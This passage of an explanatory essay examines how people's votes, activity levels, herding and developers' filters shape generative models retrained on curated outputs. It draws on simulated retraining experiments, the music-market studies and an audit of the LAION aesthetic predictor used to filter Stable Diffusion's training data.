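(Σw)² / Σw²,

which is the number of equally active people whose average opinion would be equally uncertain. If everyone casts the same number of votes, it equals the number of people.

Suppose 10 people cast 550 votes each, 90 cast 40 and 900 cast one, for a total of 10,000 votes. The squares of their individual vote counts add up to 3,169,900, so the effective number of voters is 100,000,000 / 3,169,900, or about 32. On an evenly divided question, the standard error is 8.9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for a poll that counts each of the 1,000 people once.

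Retraining magnifies such errors. Suppose the wider population is split evenly between people with group 1's tastes and group 2's, and the model starts with equal amounts of A and B. If chance gives A's supporters one standard error more than half the weight, and the same people keep or discard outputs in every round, A's share after ten rounds is 95 percent. With 1,000 equally active people, it would be 63 percent.

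The ten most active people in this example cast 55 percent of the votes, so if they agree, they outvote the other 990. The effective number doesn't measure who has power. Activity is also uneven on Community Notes, where users of the social network X rate notes that add context to posts. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that about 20 percent of users give roughly 80 percent of the ratings. This split alone limits the effective number of voters to 31 percent of the head count.

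#### Developers who change the weights

Some developers deliberately reduce the influence of very active users. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *InitGen*, describe an assistant on OPPO phones with over 150 million monthly users. It suggests queries when someone opens it, and the model that writes the suggestions learns from clicks. The developers group users by past activity and give each group the weight

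σ(average click-through rate − group's click-through rate) + 0.5,

where σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. With rates in percentage points, a group one point above average gets a weight of 0.77, and a group one point below gets 1.23.

This correction is mild, because the weight always lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The developers soften it further by taking the geometric mean with a second weight, based on how highly another model ranked the suggestions. If they applied this to the 1,000 people above and the second weight were 1 for everyone, the effective number of voters could rise from 32 to at most 51. They also train only on recent records, so a user's influence eventually expires. In a live test, the whole system raised click-through rates from 0.95 to 1.61 percent, but the test didn't measure the effect of the activity weights separately.

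*Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users* recommends giving more weight to very active users with niche tastes, because their data improved recommendations for mainstream users too. Both systems set weights to improve performance rather than to represent people equally.

### Who decides what people can vote on

Agenda power is the power to decide which options people can vote on. On an image generator, the people who write the prompts hold much of it. Someone who asks for a castle gets four castles and picks one, which enters the dataset. Because nobody votes between castles and bicycles, the number of castles in the dataset depends on how many prompts ask for one. If one group writes nine times as many prompts as another and both keep one image per prompt, nine tenths of the dataset shows subjects the first group asked for.

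When people mostly see outputs that others have posted, which outputs they can choose among depends on who controls the feed. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) contrasts TikTok, which decides what its personalised feed shows, with Bluesky, a social network where users can build feeds for other people and set the rules for those feeds.

Developers have agenda power when they filter outputs. If f(x) is the fraction of outputs of kind x that pass the filter, the keep-or-discard update becomes

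p′(x) = p(x) · f(x) · k(x) / (average of f · k over all outputs).

In the original example, a filter that removes three in ten As and nothing else lowers A's effective keep rate from 0.64 to 0.45. This is below B's rate of 0.46, so B takes over. A rule about image quality could have this effect by accident. If the filter removes every A, A cannot come back, however much the public prefers it.

The formula gives the same result whether the developer filters before or after people choose, but filtering first loses the evidence of what people would have chosen. The OPPO assistant generates more suggestions than it shows, and Shi and colleagues point out that the hidden ones get no feedback, however good they are. They therefore label the whole generated set as good if a user clicks any suggestion on the screen, so a suggestion that nobody saw can get credit for a click on a different one.

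### A developer and a public taking turns

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a model's owner and the public both curate its training data. The analysis gives each a single fixed reward function, so it leaves out disagreement within the public. In each round, the owner picks outputs from pools by the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the next model on them. The public then picks from the new model's outputs, and these picks are added to the dataset the owner chooses from in the next round.

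The long-run result depends on which outputs each side values most highly:

| Relation between the two sides' favourites | What survives |
|---|---|
| Identical | The shared favourites |
| Partly overlapping | Only the favourites they share |
| Disjoint | Those of the owner's favourites that the public likes best |

Everything else disappears exponentially fast. The table suggests that a public with very different tastes can choose only among the options the owner already likes best. Falahati and colleagues attribute this to a first-mover advantage.

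#### Where the owner's priority comes from

The owner's priority actually comes from an assumption about training. Falahati and colleagues assume that the next model exactly reproduces the owner's selection:

p′(x) = p(x) · H_O(x),

where H_O is the growth factor produced by the owner's picks. The public's picks join the dataset, but they appear nowhere in this equation. Taken literally, it describes a loop with a single curator, which ends with all the owner's favourites in their original proportions. The public would then have no influence, even over which of those favourites survive. The second and third rows of the table therefore require the public's picks to affect the next model in some way.

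Now suppose they affect it fully, so that each model reproduces what is left after both sides have picked. With large pools, the owner's picks multiply each share by exp(r_O(x)), the public's picks multiply it by exp(r_P(x)), and both steps rescale the shares to add up to one. The combined update is

p′(x) = p(x) · exp(r_O(x) + r_P(x)) / E[exp(r_O + r_P)].

The order makes no difference, and the output with the highest total reward comes to dominate. Shared favourites still dominate if they exist, but otherwise the owner's preferences have no priority.

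For instance, suppose the owner has group 1's tastes and the public has group 2's. Adding rewards is the same as multiplying values, so A and B each score 10 × 1 = 10, while C scores 4 × 4 = 16. Starting from equal shares, C makes up 98 percent of the model's output after ten rounds. Yet C loses under keep-or-discard and when one random person picks from a large pool. Two successive selections favour compromise because an output has to satisfy both sides to survive.

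The results in all three rows of the table could be true together if the public's picks had a growing total effect but counted for less and less relative to the owner's. The outcome would then depend on the owner's taste, with the public's picks only breaking ties.

Whose choices the next model is trained on matters more than who chooses first. A company that trains only on outputs it selected from its own logs fits the assumption made by Falahati and colleagues. If it trains instead on pictures people chose to post, the public has a real share in the decision, even when the company filtered the pictures before anyone saw them.

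Picking first can still help when pools are small. Falahati (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models*, stresses that the order of curation shapes the result. A calculation that leaves out C and has both sides pick from pools of two illustrates this. If the owner picks first, A takes over when its starting share is above about 40 percent, and B takes over otherwise. If the public picks first, A needs about 60 percent. With very large pools, A and B would keep their starting shares forever, whichever side picked first.

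#### The impossibility theorem

Falahati and colleagues also prove that if the two sides have different sets of favourites, the process can't have all three of these properties:

- **Full coverage:** outputs that only the owner ranks highest and outputs that only the public ranks highest both survive.
- **Symmetric influence:** the result stays the same if the owner and the public swap tastes.
- **Independence from the start:** any two starting models that produce every output lead to the same result.

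With only A and B and very large pools, both favourites survive and neither side has an advantage, but their final shares are the ones the first model happened to produce. Adding C removes this dependence, but C then replaces both favourites.

The theorem applies to two parties who select one after the other. Falahati and colleagues present it as a limit on all repeated curation by Bradley-Terry choice, which is too broad. If a randomly chosen curator picks from each large pool, and the two groups have equal weight, the A, B, C example ends with half A and half B from any starting model that produces all three. Both groups' favourites survive, and swapping the groups' tastes doesn't change the result. A developer can therefore avoid the conflict by letting the two parties select from separate pools.

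Another of their theorems states that neither side can gain by misrepresenting its tastes. This is trivially true for a public whose picks never reach the model, but false if both sides' picks count fully. For example, a public that acted as if B were worth 100 to it instead of 10 would raise B's score to 100 and replace C with its own favourite.

#### Tests with points and with GPT-2

Falahati and colleagues first tested their results on points in a plane. In the disjoint case, the owner and the public preferred separate circles, and a simple model trained on 100 points the owner had picked. Each round, the public could only add 50 of the model's new points to the dataset. After 100 rounds, the points had gathered in the part of the owner's circle that the public liked best. The sum of rewards was equally high at the nearest edge of the public's circle, so the owner had an advantage in this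 set-up, where every model learned directly from the owner's picks.

The other test used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and assumed that the owner and the public cared only about the number of words in a response. In each round, the owner selected 1,000 sentences, the model trained on them and wrote 2,000 responses, and the public selected 1,000 of those. When both sides wanted four words, the average length reached four within ten rounds. When their preferred ranges overlapped, the average settled at three to four words.

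The disjoint case is harder to interpret because the paper gives the owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another. The public wanted five or six words, and the average length first moved towards the owner's range and then rose to about four. If the owner's range was one to three, the model ended between the two ranges, which looks like a compromise. If it was three to four, the model ended at the owner's preferred length closest to the public's, as the theorem predicts, although a compromise could also have produced that result.

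### When tastes follow the model

If people's tastes are fixed, the starting model usually matters only when options tie, when it never produces some of them, or when pools are small. Wei and colleagues show that it matters far more if people come to like what they see. They describe taste as a list of weights on features, such as the subject of a picture, and an output's reward measures how well its features match those weights. After each round, tastes move a fraction β of the way towards the new model's average output:

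new taste = (1 − β) · old taste + β · (average features of the new model's outputs).

Suppose people like warm and cold pictures equally, and the first model produces 60 percent warm ones. With fixed tastes and large pools, the share would stay at 60 percent. But if tastes move a tenth of the way towards the model in each round, people begin to prefer warm pictures slightly, their picks make the next model warmer, and the warmer model strengthens the preference. With moderately consistent choices (a sharpness of 1 in the formula of Wei and colleagues), the warm share reaches 80 percent after ten rounds and over 99 percent after twenty. If the first model had produced 60 percent cold pictures, cold would have won in the same way. In either case, the developers who assembled the original training data would have determined the outcome.

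Wei and colleagues prove that without reference data, the model can settle permanently on producing any single output, with people's tastes matching it. This is certain to happen if the model starts close enough to producing only that output, people's tastes start close enough to the output's features, and no other output has the same features. They call this winner lock-in.

Wei and colleagues' experiments show lock-in clearly but give less evidence about drifting tastes. At the start, about 10 percent of an image model's pictures were aeroplanes, one of the ten kinds it produced. When simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, that share rose above 95 percent in 20 rounds, and when they preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. In these runs β was only 0.01, so about 82 percent of the original taste would remain after 20 rounds even without reinforcement. Fixed tastes would have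 produced much the same result. When the researchers raised β to 0.3, aeroplanes spread more slowly, because the users first grew used to the model's balanced mix.

They also sketch a version with several groups, each with its own tastes and speed of change, but do not work out its long-run behaviour. In this version, a group's decisions affect other people's tastes as well as the model. Someone who looks at many pictures but never keeps any has no vote, but their tastes drift towards the tastes of people who keep pictures.

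#### Reference data as reserved seats

Enough reference data removes the dependence on the starting point even when tastes drift. To guarantee this for fixed tastes and pools of four, Zhao and colleagues require a three-quarters share of reference data. For drifting tastes, Wei and colleagues need a much stricter condition. At the choice sharpness in the warm and cold example, the guarantee requires more than 99.7 percent reference data. At the sharpness in their experiments, it requires that fewer than one example in ten billion be curated.

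These bounds cover the worst case, and much less reference data than they require was enough in practice. With 90 percent reference data, spread evenly over the ten kinds of picture, the model stayed close to an even mix whether users began by preferring aeroplanes or cats. With 50 percent, aeroplanes levelled off at about half of the output.

Whoever chooses the reference data can use it to maintain a minimum share for particular kinds of output. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8 percent of the pictures, although users preferred aeroplanes. Their method produced a training set with 33 percent reference data, almost all of it divided equally among these four kinds. After 20 rounds, each made up between 8.4 and 11.3 percent of the pictures. An evenly mixed reference source left all four below 8 percent, even though it supplied half of the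 training data.

The method depends on how faithfully the model learns. GPT-2 produced an unequal mix of news topics even when trained only on an equal mix of articles. Wei and colleagues raised their target for world news to compensate, but world news still reached only 14 percent instead of the intended 15.

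## Controlled experiments with simulated curators and with people

The proofs assume that a new model exactly reproduces the mix of outputs people selected, and that people choose independently of one another. Experimenters have tested these assumptions separately. Some retrain real models for many rounds but use a program to select the outputs. Others have thousands of people choose among songs or comments displayed with earlier visitors' votes, but don't train a model on the choices.

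### One simulated taste

Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as planes and cats. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 new pictures, a simulated curator kept 2,500 of them by the Bradley-Terry formula, and the researchers retrained the generator on the pictures the curator kept. The rewards came from a classifier, a program that estimates the probability that a picture belongs to each class. It classified 92 percent of test photographs correctly.

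In one experiment, a picture's reward was five times its estimated probability of showing a plane. The curator was therefore about 148 (e⁵) times as likely to pick an obvious plane as an obvious cat from the same pool. Planes took over the generator's output within ten rounds, as the theorem for a shared taste predicts.

Another experiment rewarded any picture that the classifier assigned to a class with high confidence, whichever class it was. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became more unequal with every round. Human curators could accidentally have the same effect if they keep only pictures that are easy to recognise. Subjects that the generator draws less clearly would then become rarer, even if nobody dislikes them.

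When real photographs made up two thirds of each training set, the ten classes stayed roughly equal. The average reward still rose before levelling off, so selection continued to have an effect.

### Two simulated tastes

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* repeats the experiment over 25 rounds with simulated curators who like different classes. When there are two curators, each has a weight, which is the probability that it makes any given pick. According to the paper's theorem, when two curators' tastes differ this much, each curator's preferred classes should end up with a share of the output roughly proportional to that curator's weight.

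The paper uses entropy to measure how evenly the pictures are spread over the ten classes. Entropy is 0 if all pictures belong to one class and 2.30 if all ten classes are equally common. The table compares the measured entropy with the value it would have if two classes shared the output exactly in proportion to the weights.

| Weight of the minority taste | Entropy of a proportional split | Measured entropy |
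|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.098 |
| 0.4 | 0.673 | 0.791 |
| 0.3 | 0.611 | 0.036 |
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.113 |
| 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.010 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.032 |

At weights of 0.5 and 0.4, the entropy is higher than any two classes could produce, so the generator was still making some pictures that neither curator preferred. At 0.3, the entropy is 0.036, which means the output has almost no variety and is nearly the same as with no second curator. If only the two favourite classes were left, the smaller one would make up about 0.6 percent of the output, although its supporters made 30 percent of the decisions.

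Measured entropy is higher at 0.2 than at 0.3, so these figures also contain some noise, and the exact point where the minority loses its share is uncertain. But entropy drops far more between 0.4 and 0.3 than it varies among the lower rows.

#### Why the minority might have disappeared

One possible cause is the size of the pools. Suppose the minority's favourite has fallen to a small share b of the output. A pool of K pictures then contains one with probability about K · b. If minority curators have weight q and always pick their favourite when they see it, its share in the next round is about q · K · b. The favourite can recover only if q · K is greater than 1. With pools of four, as on Midjourney, a preference that determines less than a quarter of the decisions would disappear, however strong it was.

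Pools of three would produce the pattern in the table, because 0.4 × 3 is above 1 and 0.3 × 3 is below it. However, if each of the 50,000 pictures appeared in one pool and each pool had one winner, the pools held 20 pictures. The favourite class of a minority with 30 percent of the decisions should then survive easily, because 0.3 × 20 is 6. It would disappear only if the retrained generator produced it at less than about a sixth of the rate in the training set, which would be a serious failure of learning.

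Whichever explanation is right, a minority in a real retraining loop can't count on a share equal to its weight.

The prediction of proportional shares was much more accurate in a simpler test, where the outputs were points in a plane and the two curators preferred points near different centres. Each pool held 100 points. After 50 rounds, each centre's share closely matched its curator's weight, for weights from 0.1 to 0.9. The set-up made this easier, because from the tenth round the researchers fitted a model with exactly two clusters, one for each taste. When the centres were less than about two units apart, the clusters merged into a compromise between them.

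#### More tastes, and texts of different lengths

With two to five equally weighted tastes on CIFAR-10, variety rose with each added taste. The pictures' distance from real photographs, on a standard measure, fell from 77.6 with two tastes to 35.9 with five. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* interprets this drop as higher quality. But the real photographs cover all ten classes evenly, so a generator that makes five kinds of picture will score better than one that makes two, even if its individual pictures are no better.

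The paper also tests a small GPT-2-style language model with two simulated readers whose rewards depend only on text length. Each reader's reward falls by one for every word a text is over or under that reader's preferred length. The readers have equal weight, and over 20 rounds the researchers vary the distance between the two preferred lengths.

The further apart the two readers' preferred lengths were, the more varied the lengths of the model's texts remained. This rules out a collapse onto one compromise length, but it doesn't fit the theory's prediction of a split between the two preferred lengths very well. If the model wrote half its texts at each length, the entropy would be the same whether the lengths were five words apart or fifty. Because entropy grew with distance, the model probably also wrote many texts of other lengths. Both readers always had equal weight, so the test can't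 show whether a minority reader would keep a proportional share.

### Scorers trained on people's ratings

A classifier's estimate that a picture shows a plane is a poor substitute for human taste, so one experiment in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* instead uses three scorers that other researchers trained on people's judgements of images: PickScore, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor. Of the retraining experiments described here, this one comes closest to using real curators.

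When one scorer made all the selections, the distance from real photographs ended at roughly 60 to 72, compared with 52 to 58 with two scorers and about 44 with all three. Leaving a scorer out also removed its influence on variety. After selection by PickScore and ImageReward, for example, the pictures' aesthetic scores were about as uniform as after selection by a single scorer.

This suggests that the filters developers apply to web images may remove a kind of variety unless some part of the selection rewards it. But the three scorers differ from three groups of voters, because each already merges many people's judgements into a single number. The scorers' standards also stay fixed, whereas people can tire or change their standards when they see what others chose.

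Another experiment used Qwen-2.5, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and two scorers, one for helpfulness and one for safety. In each of 30 rounds, the model wrote 500 responses and the researchers retrained it on a selection of them. Selecting only for helpfulness made the model less safe, and selecting only for safety made it less helpful. Giving both scorers equal weight kept helpfulness and safety competitive and preserved a more varied vocabulary.

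### Models that train on each other's outputs

In all of these experiments, a model learns only from its own outputs, perhaps mixed with photographs. On the web, a developer's crawler also collects what other companies' models produced and what their users liked. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) studied two image generators that share data in this way. One generator's simulated users liked warm colours, and the other's liked cool colours.

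Both generators started from the same 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. In every round, each generator trained on 8,000 pictures, half real and half selected by simulated users. The researchers then added 2,000 selected pictures to the warm generator's training set, which raised the selected share from 50 to 60 percent. They compared the results in six settings, which differed in how many of each generator's synthetic pictures came from the other generator.

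When the warm generator took at most 30 percent of its synthetic pictures from the cool one, the additional curation usually raised its users' reward, as intended. When it relied more heavily on the cool generator, the same addition lowered their reward. The developer had tried to give its users more influence but had also added choices made by users with opposite tastes. A model trained entirely on pictures people chose can therefore still move away from what its own users want.

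Zhang and colleagues argue that feedback between models can reverse the effect of curation even without such a direct conflict. In their example, a text model and an image model respond to each other. Curation pushes the captions towards a quality that users like, but at the point where both models stop changing, the captions have less of it than before. The arithmetic is correct, but simple retraining would never reach that point, because with the example's numbers each round enlarges some deviations from it by a factor of about 1.6. The experiment with warm and cool pictures is stronger evidence, since both generators did settle in that case.

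In another test, one small language model summarised long articles and another paraphrased short texts. Each trained only on the other's data. Each improved on the other's kind of text, but their scores on their own tasks hardly changed. People's choices about one type of prompt may therefore have little influence on how a model answers a very different type.

Curators can also mislead a model on purpose. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, found that enough dishonest choices can shift the model's outputs away from what its other users want, and that adding real data doesn't always prevent this.

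### People who can see how others voted

Simulated curators never copy each other. People may, and if they do, a hundred votes contain less information than a hundred separate opinions.

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran an experiment with 14,341 visitors to a music website that listed 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors who chose to play a song had to rate it from one to five stars, and then decided whether to keep it by downloading it or to discard it.

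About a fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The website randomly assigned each of the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds began with the same songs and zero downloads. If the download counts had no influence, the worlds should have differed only by chance.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in every world. Both times, downloads were more unequally distributed in all eight worlds than in the group without counts. The hits also differed between worlds by more than chance could explain. Quality still mattered, since the songs that did best without visible counts seldom failed in the eight worlds and the worst seldom succeeded, but almost any other result was possible.

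About the same share of plays led to a download in the eight worlds as in the group without counts. The shares were 30 and 29 percent in the first experiment, and 40 and 39 percent in the second. Visible counts therefore mainly changed which songs people kept. We can't tell from these totals whether the counts changed people's opinions of a song or just led them to play the popular ones.

Inequality and unpredictability were greater in the second experiment, which listed the songs by popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. This suggests that display order strengthens the influence of earlier votes, but visitors were not randomly assigned to the two experiments, which ran one after the other. The share of women rose from 36 to 74 percent between them, though Salganik and colleagues doubt that the change in visitors had much effect.

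*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which researchers inverted the download counts people saw so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

#### A single planted vote

In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor measured the effect on a working website where users could vote comments up or down, much as on Reddit. Over five months, according to MIT News, the researchers randomly assigned 101,281 comments to start with an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote or, for comparison, no artificial vote.

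A planted upvote made a positive rating 32 percent more likely and raised comments' final ratings by 25 percent on average. Planted downvotes had no such lasting effect. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that some users followed the negative vote while others corrected it, and that the two reactions cancelled out over time.

A planted vote might attract different voters or change how the same people vote. The researchers could compare these explanations because they observed the same users many times. Both kinds of planted vote drew more people to a comment, but Taylor reports little evidence that an upvote attracted mainly those who tend to vote positively. The proportion of upvotes did change within groups of similar users, so at least part of the effect came from people judging the same comment differently.

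#### How herding would affect retraining

Herding reduces the effective number of voters even if everyone votes equally often. If n votes on an item all have the same correlation ρ with one another, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred votes are worth about nine, and even a million are worth no more than ten.

Yet this may affect a retraining loop less than a music chart. Downloads are counted for each song, whereas a model learns from kinds of output, and every new picture starts without votes. By chance, a warm picture may do better today and a cold one tomorrow. If a developer keeps thousands of pictures and weights them equally, most of these accidents cancel out.

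The random effects of herding do not cancel out if a few hits dominate the training set. Suppose a developer weights 10,000 pictures by their upvotes, and herding has given 100 of them half of all upvotes. By the formula for unequal weights, the dataset is then worth only about 400 equally weighted pictures, so the mix of kinds of picture depends much more on chance. A feed that promotes new pictures because they resemble earlier hits would cause a different problem, because one picture's luck would then help other pictures of the same kind.

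How people's choices enter the training data also matters. On Midjourney, people choose among four new images that nobody has voted on, so visible scores can't influence which one they upscale. Upvotes on a public gallery or forum are much more exposed to herding.

### Newer experiments, and votes on AI outputs

Other people's opinions could be especially likely to sway how someone judges an AI output when its quality is hard to assess. *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information* (2025) asked people what they saw in inkblots and then showed them strangers' opinions. The more complex the inkblot, the less confident people were and the more easily the opinions swayed them. An answer to a difficult technical question may leave a reader just as unsure, though the study didn't test this.

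Showing earlier votes can also improve discussion. In an experiment on large public Facebook pages, reported in *Discussion quality diffuses in the digital public square* (2017), researchers chose at random whether to sort comments by recency or by reactions. When comments were sorted by reactions, people saw better comments and wrote better replies.

Recognition from others might change how much people post, and so change their activity weight. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) tested this on Reddit between April 2025 and January 2026 in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*. They selected 2,442 posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users and gave most contributors an award, either from an account that looked human or from an obvious bot.

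The awards did not make people contribute more over the next 12 hours. Recipients who learned that a bot had picked them by lottery contributed slightly less than the comparison group, but this could be due to chance, because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number. An award is also a rarer and more personal signal than an upvote, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary votes.

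People may also treat an output differently if they know or suspect that AI produced it. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) compared participants' ratings of human-written and AI-altered posts without telling them which were which. Participants rated the two kinds about equally trustworthy and transparent. Those who said they judged posts by whether they "sounded like AI" rated the altered ones lower, but participants could identify altered posts only slightly better than chance.

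On a site without labels, then, AI text may compete with human text on nearly equal terms. Labels could change this. The LinkedIn study cites earlier work in which people trusted profiles less when they believed AI had written some of them, although people had written them all. If curators penalise labelled outputs, labelling would favour whatever people post without a label.

### What an experiment with both would require

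None of these studies lets people choose among a model's outputs and then retrains the model on their choices. The CIFAR-10 experiments show how a generator's errors accumulate, but they use formulas in place of human curators. The song and comment experiments do show how people influence each other, but people's votes don't change the songs or comments. Nobody has therefore measured whether herding and imperfect learning make each other worse.

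Researchers could test how herding affects the models themselves by giving several groups of people identical copies of a model, much as Salganik and colleagues created separate worlds, and retraining each copy on its own group's choices. Only some groups would see earlier votes, and researchers would compare their retrained copies with those of the other groups.

The main obstacle is the number of decisions needed. A CIFAR-10 experiment with 2,500 picks in each of 25 rounds uses 62,500 picks for a single model, whereas the people in each world of the music experiments made only about 800 to 1,000 downloads. A large platform could supply enough decisions. In *Social Media Comments*, Donati and Song (2026) used Facebook's testing tools to randomise which comments appeared under posts in an experiment that reached a million users.

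## Records of image curation: how a few raters shaped a training set

Outside the laboratory, developers train models on people's choices. In the best-documented case, 294 volunteers on Discord scored AI-generated images, and a small program learned to predict such scores. Developers then used its predictions to choose among 2.37 billion pictures from the web and trained the first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion on those they kept.

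### Who gave the ratings

The volunteers used a bot that John David Pressman, then a researcher at Stability AI, had shared in AI-art communities. The bot generated images from their prompts, and they scored images from 1 to 10. Pressman, writing as JD-P in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions Bot*, said the purpose was to guide AI images "into better satisfying human preferences". Biderman reports in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* that the resulting dataset of the same name (SAC) contains over 238,000 images from more than 40,000 prompts, along with over 176,000 ratings. Every participant agreed to release their prompts, images and ratings into the public domain.

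Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) report in *The Algorithmic Gaze* that the 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4 percent of the ratings. Those 50 averaged about 3,100 ratings each, compared with about 90 for each of the other 244, so the effective number of voters was at most 65. *Models All The Way Down*, by Buschek and Thorp, quotes the dataset's makers warning that a "handful of users" submitted most of the ratings. The makers also assumed, without a survey, that the volunteers lived mostly in the United States and Europe, and expected their tastes to lean towards fantasy and the "nerdy".

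The other large source of ratings was a photography contest. In 2012, computer-vision researchers copied about 255,000 photographs and their scores from dpchallenge.com, an English-language website where members vote on each other's entries. They called the dataset Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA). Buschek and Thorp found that the site's top 50 reviewers had given more than 7.5 million reviews, an average of over 150,000 each. Of the 41 who stated where they lived, 95 percent were in the United States, Canada or Europe.

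Despite these large totals, AVA's ratings are much less concentrated among a few people than SAC's. Its photographs have an average of 210 ratings each, or nearly 54 million in total. Even if that total included all 7.5 million reviews by the top 50 reviewers, they would make up only about 14 percent of it. The share may be lower, because the leaderboard could include reviews from after 2012.

A third dataset, LAION-Logos, contains logos that 18 volunteers rated. Taylor and colleagues give these figures for the three:

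| Dataset | Images | Share of all images | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | 60% | 210.1 |
| SAC | 146,372 | 34% | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 6% | 1.5 |

The predictor learned from average scores, so an AI-generated image rated by one person counted as much as a photograph rated by 200. One rating in SAC, the dataset of AI images, therefore had about 175 times the weight of one in AVA, the dataset of contest photographs. If the 50 busiest SAC volunteers rated typical SAC images, they supplied about 30 percent of all the scores the predictor learned from, and the 54 million contest votes in AVA supplied only twice that share.

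Averaging also removed information that AVA had kept. Contest members judged how well a photograph suited a theme, and photographs on unpleasant themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. AVA's makers had recorded the full spread of votes for each photograph, and found that voters disagreed most about unconventional ones. A picture that half the voters love and half dislike can have the same average score as one that everybody finds mediocre.

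### From ratings to a rule for billions of pictures

LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open training data, built the predictor. *LAION-AESTHETICS*, by LAION's founder Schuhmann (2022), describes a first version trained on only 5,000 SAC ratings. The second version used all three datasets.

The predictor doesn't work on the picture itself. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, first converts the picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its content and style. The predictor multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

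score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b,

where the z's are the numbers from CLIP, and training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the scores come close to people's ratings. A rating therefore affects the score of every picture with a similar embedding.

Schuhmann also tried more complicated predictors. Some matched the ratings slightly better, but the simple one was chosen because its top-ranked pictures looked best "in our subjective view". Taylor and colleagues found a video in which Schuhmann also cites personal taste as his reason for including each dataset once. That decision gave SAC its large weight, so one person's taste determined how much other people's ratings counted.

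LAION then scored the 2.37 billion pictures in its collection that had English captions, and published subsets with different minimum scores. About 600 million pictures, or one in four, scored 5 or higher. Only 12 million reached 6, and 625,000, or one in 3,800, reached 6.5. A developer who picks one of these subsets discards every picture that scored below its minimum.

A cutoff can remove all the pictures a minority prefers in a single step. Suppose 60 percent of the ratings come from people who give warm pictures an 8 and cold ones a 4, and the other 40 percent come from people with the opposite taste. If the predictor learns the averages correctly, warm pictures score 6.4 and cold ones 5.6. A cutoff of 5 keeps both kinds, but a cutoff of 6 removes every cold picture. Keep-or-discard choices in a retraining loop need many rounds to do this.

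The developers of Stable Diffusion's first version trained it on the subset with scores of 5 or higher. Buschek and Thorp write that Midjourney used the subset too, but LAION's announcement names only Stable Diffusion. Votes on AI-generated images therefore helped determine which photographs and paintings a new generator learned from. Researchers also use the predictor to grade the pictures that image generators produce, so the same raters' tastes can influence both what a model learns and how its pictures are graded.

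### What passes the filter

Taylor and colleagues audited the predictor with a cutoff of 6.5, which researchers often use to select pictures for fine-tuning. Among the 1.2 billion pictures that scored at least 4.5, they first compared the captions of those above and below the cutoff. They calculated whether each term occurred above the cutoff more or less often than chance would predict.

Captions that mention women, Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were overrepresented above the cutoff, while captions that mention men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims were underrepresented. Captions that mention Asian or African people passed the cutoff at a higher rate than those that mention Europeans, but this is hard to interpret because people seldom write in a caption that someone is white. The predictor doesn't take captions as input, so these differences must come from the kinds of picture that the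 captions accompany.

The researchers also scored 249,351 images of works in New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher. The table shows some of the museum's departments.

| Department | Median score | Images scoring 6.5 or higher | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 5.73 | 35 | 2,289 |
| Photographs | 5.41 | 15 | 6,685 |
| Asian Art | 4.93 | 60 | 30,597 |
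| The American Wing | 4.86 | 49 | 12,292 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 4.71 | 0 | 6,191 |
| Egyptian Art | 4.65 | 0 | 13,269 |
| Islamic Art | 4.56 | 0 | 13,054 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 4.30 | 0 | 30,011 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor's scores reflect white, Western tastes in art. Japanese prints did well, with Hokusai and Hiroshige alone accounting for 55 of the 177 images. But the researchers point out that Western artists have long admired Japanese art.

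Yet Greek and Roman art, which Westerners have prized for centuries, has the lowest median score in the museum. Photographs of vases, statues and tools seem to score badly whichever culture made them, and some departments contain far more objects than others. Comparing only paintings from different cultures would be a better test of cultural bias.

Judging by the medians, the cutoff of 5 used for Stable Diffusion would keep more than half of the European paintings and more than half of the photographs, but fewer than half of the images in every other department in the table. This milder cutoff would still change the mix considerably, though it wouldn't remove whole departments.

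The predictor's bias toward realism is clearer in a second collection, 81,444 works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. Nearly all are by Western artists, so cultural differences affect the comparison less. The predictor gave 11.7 percent of the cityscapes a score of at least 6.5, compared with 0.6 percent of the illustrations and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings. The filter would keep 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted French street scenes, while works by Picasso and Warhol scored lower.

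### Raters, encoder or websites?

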